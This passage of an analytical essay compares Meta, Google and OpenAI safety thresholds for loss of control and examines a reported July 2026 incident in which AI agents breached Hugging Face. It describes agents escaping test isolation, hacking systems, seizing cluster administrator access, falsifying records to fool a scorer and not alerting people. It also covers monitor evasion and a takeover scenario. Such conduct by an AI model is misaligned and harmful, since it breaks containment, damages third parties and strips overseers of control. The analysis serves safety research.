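| Evaluation before deployment | AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can assess them | The model can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or AI progress is much faster than in the past |
| Evaluation before deployment | Behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use | The model recognises tests and adapts to them without getting caught |
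| Monitoring in operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | The model does this undetected while pursuing a second task alongside its main one |
| Monitoring in operation | The model changes its behaviour to evade its monitors | The model does this undetected while pursuing a second task alongside its main one |

These tests apply only to models that pass an easier checkpoint, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. For hidden behaviour, Meta also treats a model as reaching the threshold if Meta can't rule out the ability with reasonable confidence. This is sensible because a model that was good at hiding its behaviour would produce little direct evidence of it.

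Meta also tests propensities. Its illustrative criteria are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. A model that misbehaved in half of the trials would apparently meet the second criterion. Meta says it may revise these figures and will weigh them with other evidence.

The framework gets from a failed control to a catastrophe in four steps. Meta states all of them except the third, which its argument needs:

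1. Many paths to catastrophe pass through the failure of one or more of the same few controls.
2. It is unrealistic to assume that an AI system will always perform as intended.
3. Once a control has failed, people will not catch the system in time when it goes wrong.
4. Catastrophic harm will therefore follow eventually.

The first step shows that many possible disasters involve a failed control, but not that a failed control usually leads to disaster. Similarly, most unlocked doors don't lead to a burglary, even though most burglars come in through a door or window.

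The conclusion also depends on what the system can reach. A model that sorts holiday photographs could malfunction unobserved for years without hurting anyone. Meta's definition of loss of control excludes such cases by requiring the potential for significant real-world impact, but a significant impact can still be far short of a catastrophe.

Whether a catastrophe "eventually" follows depends on how long the failure lasts. If an unmonitored system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance that it has caused one after seven years is just over half. At 1% a year, it would take 69 years to reach one half. If engineers restored the monitoring after a month, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be under 1%, even at the higher rate. Meta's inference is therefore reasonable for a permanent failure but weak for one that people soon repair. Its definition of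 loss of control requires a failure that people cannot feasibly reverse, but its four scenarios don't include this condition.

For the same reason, the two outcomes fit poorly with the four criteria Meta applies to every outcome. They are plausible in Meta's sense because Meta can simulate the scenarios, and they are net new almost by definition, since without general-purpose AI there would be nothing to monitor. But an outcome must also be catastrophic, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A broken monitor doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, and engineers can often fix it. The outcomes meet these two criteria only if one assumes that catastrophe will follow.

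Meta acknowledges that its approach to loss of control differs from the rest of its framework and that threat modelling in this area is at an early stage. It says it omits the final harm because many of the possible harms may not be reasonably foreseeable. That is a fair reason not to specify one exact outcome, but a company could still describe several possible outcomes and how likely it thinks they are.

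### What Meta considers too immature to measure

Meta describes two more control failures but does not yet use them as thresholds:

- Loss of human oversight capacity. People can no longer effectively understand, review or override an AI's decisions, because they depend on it too much, have lost the necessary skills or face more output than they can check.
- Loss of containment. An AI gets past the organisation's boundaries, for example by copying its own weights to an outside computer, or by acquiring money and computing power and replicating itself.

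The first failure could happen without the model misbehaving. A company might hand it one reasonable task after another, so no single test would show when people lost control. Meta expects to need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring, including analysis of how its own staff use its models.

Meta also treats harm from AI that operates physical machinery separately. Its examples include drones, water treatment plants and power grids, where an AI might cause harm through its own behaviour or because someone had attacked it. The sample outcome is large-scale death, injury or property damage, which is a much clearer description of harm than the failure of a monitor.

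### Automated research and misalignment at other companies

Google and OpenAI set thresholds for models that speed up AI research, because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before people are ready for them. Google also sets a threshold for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

| Threshold | Harm named | Path to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | The model significantly undermines human control | It understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight |
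| Google, research acceleration level 1 | Society becomes less able to adapt to and govern powerful AI | Someone steals the model and uses it to develop stronger ones |
| Google, research automation level 1 | A possible catastrophe, if nobody can defend against rapidly improving AI | Someone with enough computing power, or an AI system, quickly reaches much greater abilities |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | "New challenges for human control of AI systems" | New abilities arrive faster |

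A model reaches Google's acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google calls such abilities a cross-cutting risk factor, meaning they make several other harms more likely instead of causing one of their own. Estimating the risk would require adding up the increases in all those other harms, and Google provides no figures for this.

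Google describes the theft path most clearly because it uses that path to explain how well to protect model weights. It explains much less, at these two levels, about how the model itself could become the danger without anyone stealing it.

Google and Meta also rate similar abilities differently. Google places stealth and situational awareness among its tracked levels, which are for significant but not severe harm, while Meta treats the failure of monitoring as an outcome that leads to catastrophe. This is partly because a model reaches Google's level if it can get around basic oversight, whereas Meta's harder tests require it to evade detection consistently. The two companies also seem to disagree about how much harm would follow, but neither describes that harm in detail, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

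OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration in progress between generations of models, sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a forum about AI risk, argues that this threshold comes too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months would bring almost three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to act. The post compares this with a threshold of twofold acceleration at Anthropic, where seven months would bring 14 months' worth of progress.

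The post also objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outsider had evaluated. Meta is more precise about acceleration. It looks at whether, within 18 months, models reach the top of at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release.

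The post proposes replacing OpenAI's threshold with a halt once models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would do the measuring. This threshold would be easier to check, though tasks of that length are expensive to build and run. But it needs justifying as much as a fivefold acceleration does, and readers can't tell from either number, or from Anthropic's twofold figure, what would happen to people after a model passed it. Anthropic's move towards overall risk assessments gives it more room to describe the harm in words.

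OpenAI has been more cautious than Meta about setting thresholds for control failures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 framework placed autonomous replication, sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and bypassing safety mechanisms among its research categories because OpenAI was still developing threat models for them. Its later governance framework does have tiers for loss of control.

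### The attack on Hugging Face

The first large test of these scenarios came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the results of six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of the agents' messages.

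OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody told the agents to attack another company. Many had tasks that they could not complete by the method their instructions required. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' main message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version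 of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not help them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gained access to limited private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day linked it to the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

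OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, but on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed signs.

### Which scenarios the incident resembled

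The closest match in Meta's framework is the loss of containment scenario, which Meta had set aside as too immature three months earlier. The agents crossed the boundaries of their test and acquired access and computing resources that nobody had given them. The published accounts do not describe the more dangerous parts of the scenario, in which an agent copies its own model's weights or sets itself up to run permanently elsewhere.

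The match with Meta's two monitoring scenarios is weaker. The agents did try to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they identified were small tests, and the agents tried to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators found very little reasoning about avoiding human detection, although they could not rule out having missed better-hidden attempts.

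Monitoring failed mainly because OpenAI had not turned it on for these evaluations. Both of Meta's monitoring scenarios require a model that defeats its monitors, so neither covers an organisation that leaves some activity unmonitored. A company could pass every test in Meta's table and still have such a gap in its monitoring.

The incident also differed from Meta's scenario of a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use, because these agents did their damage during the test. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. This finding is reassuring about the released product, but it also means that the tests needed more protection.

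The agents studied how their test worked and got around basic oversight, which fits Google's level for stealth and situational awareness well. Google assesses this risk for external releases and for high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating research. A routine test of an unreleased model may not count as a high-risk internal use.

Google's research thresholds and OpenAI's self-improvement threshold don't describe the attack, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to build a better AI. OpenAI's cyber threshold is more relevant, and several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at its Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, but a different model did most of the work in the attack, so that rating doesn't settle whether OpenAI's models reached Critical.

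The number of agents also mattered. None of Meta's four scenarios mentions agents working together, though Meta says it may test models in combination. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work, passed on discoveries when their own runs were ending and took risks that helped the group at the expense of their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore find its model below a threshold that a thousand copies working together would cross.

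The investigation was itself a mild example of the other scenario Meta set aside, in which people face more output than they can check. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Why it did not become a catastrophe

The damage was limited partly because the agents were only looking for information about a scorer, and some gave up on Hugging Face when it didn't help. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". With the same access, agents that tried to destroy data or spread to other companies might have done much more harm.

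Luck also helped slow the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably ended their runs. Activity had therefore fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Most of the agents that recognised the attack was wrong carried on with it. Some refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a system the agents had broken into and ask for access. In a handful of cases an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

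Most importantly, people could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening. The incident therefore doesn't meet Meta's definition of loss of control, which requires that people cannot feasibly regain control. It also doesn't refute Meta's assumption that catastrophe eventually follows loss of control, because the failure lasted weeks rather than years.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes a longer failure that could begin with agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weakening the systems meant to detect it. They could then bring in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of later models. If governments and armies also depended on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power. She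 thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a takeover, though this is an impression and not a measurement. The agents broke into the company's systems, but they did not try to stay hidden from people over the long term, and nobody has seen the later steps. One commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. The commenter may be right about the motive, but an agent that hides things to pass a test can still be dangerous. Cotra would reply that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been focused on human investigators.

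### Whether a threshold needs a described harm

The incident supports setting a threshold at the failure of a control, because a company can detect that failure early. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company that treats the failure itself as the danger can act on such an alert without first working out whether the agents are trying to get test answers or control of the company, or guessing which of the seven endings is most likely.

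Critics can reply that nobody can weigh such a threshold against anything else, because any estimate of expected harm needs a figure for the size of the harm, and the threshold doesn't include one. A company therefore can't tell whether using a month's delay to improve monitoring would save more lives than using it to build safeguards against biological weapons. It also can't distinguish well between a model that evades the monitor on a customer-service chatbot and one that does so with administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's requirement that each tracked ability have a causal pathway to severe harm reflects this concern, as does Karnofsky's demand for a plausible threat model.

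A missing description of the harm matters more when the response has larger consequences. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A failed control is reason enough to stop a test for an afternoon, because the pause disrupts little. Deciding to halt a model's development for months, or to release it with a known weakness in its monitoring, requires a fuller account of what could go wrong.

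A company could write that account by stating which systems the model can reach, how many copies run at once and how long they could act before anyone noticed, then describing the worst things they could do in that time. It wouldn't need to predict how the world would end. For the cluster that OpenAI's agents took over, these might include stealing the weights of an unreleased model, tampering with the training of the next one and attacking another company. Security specialists could estimate how likely each was, and a later incident could show whether the estimated time to detection was right.
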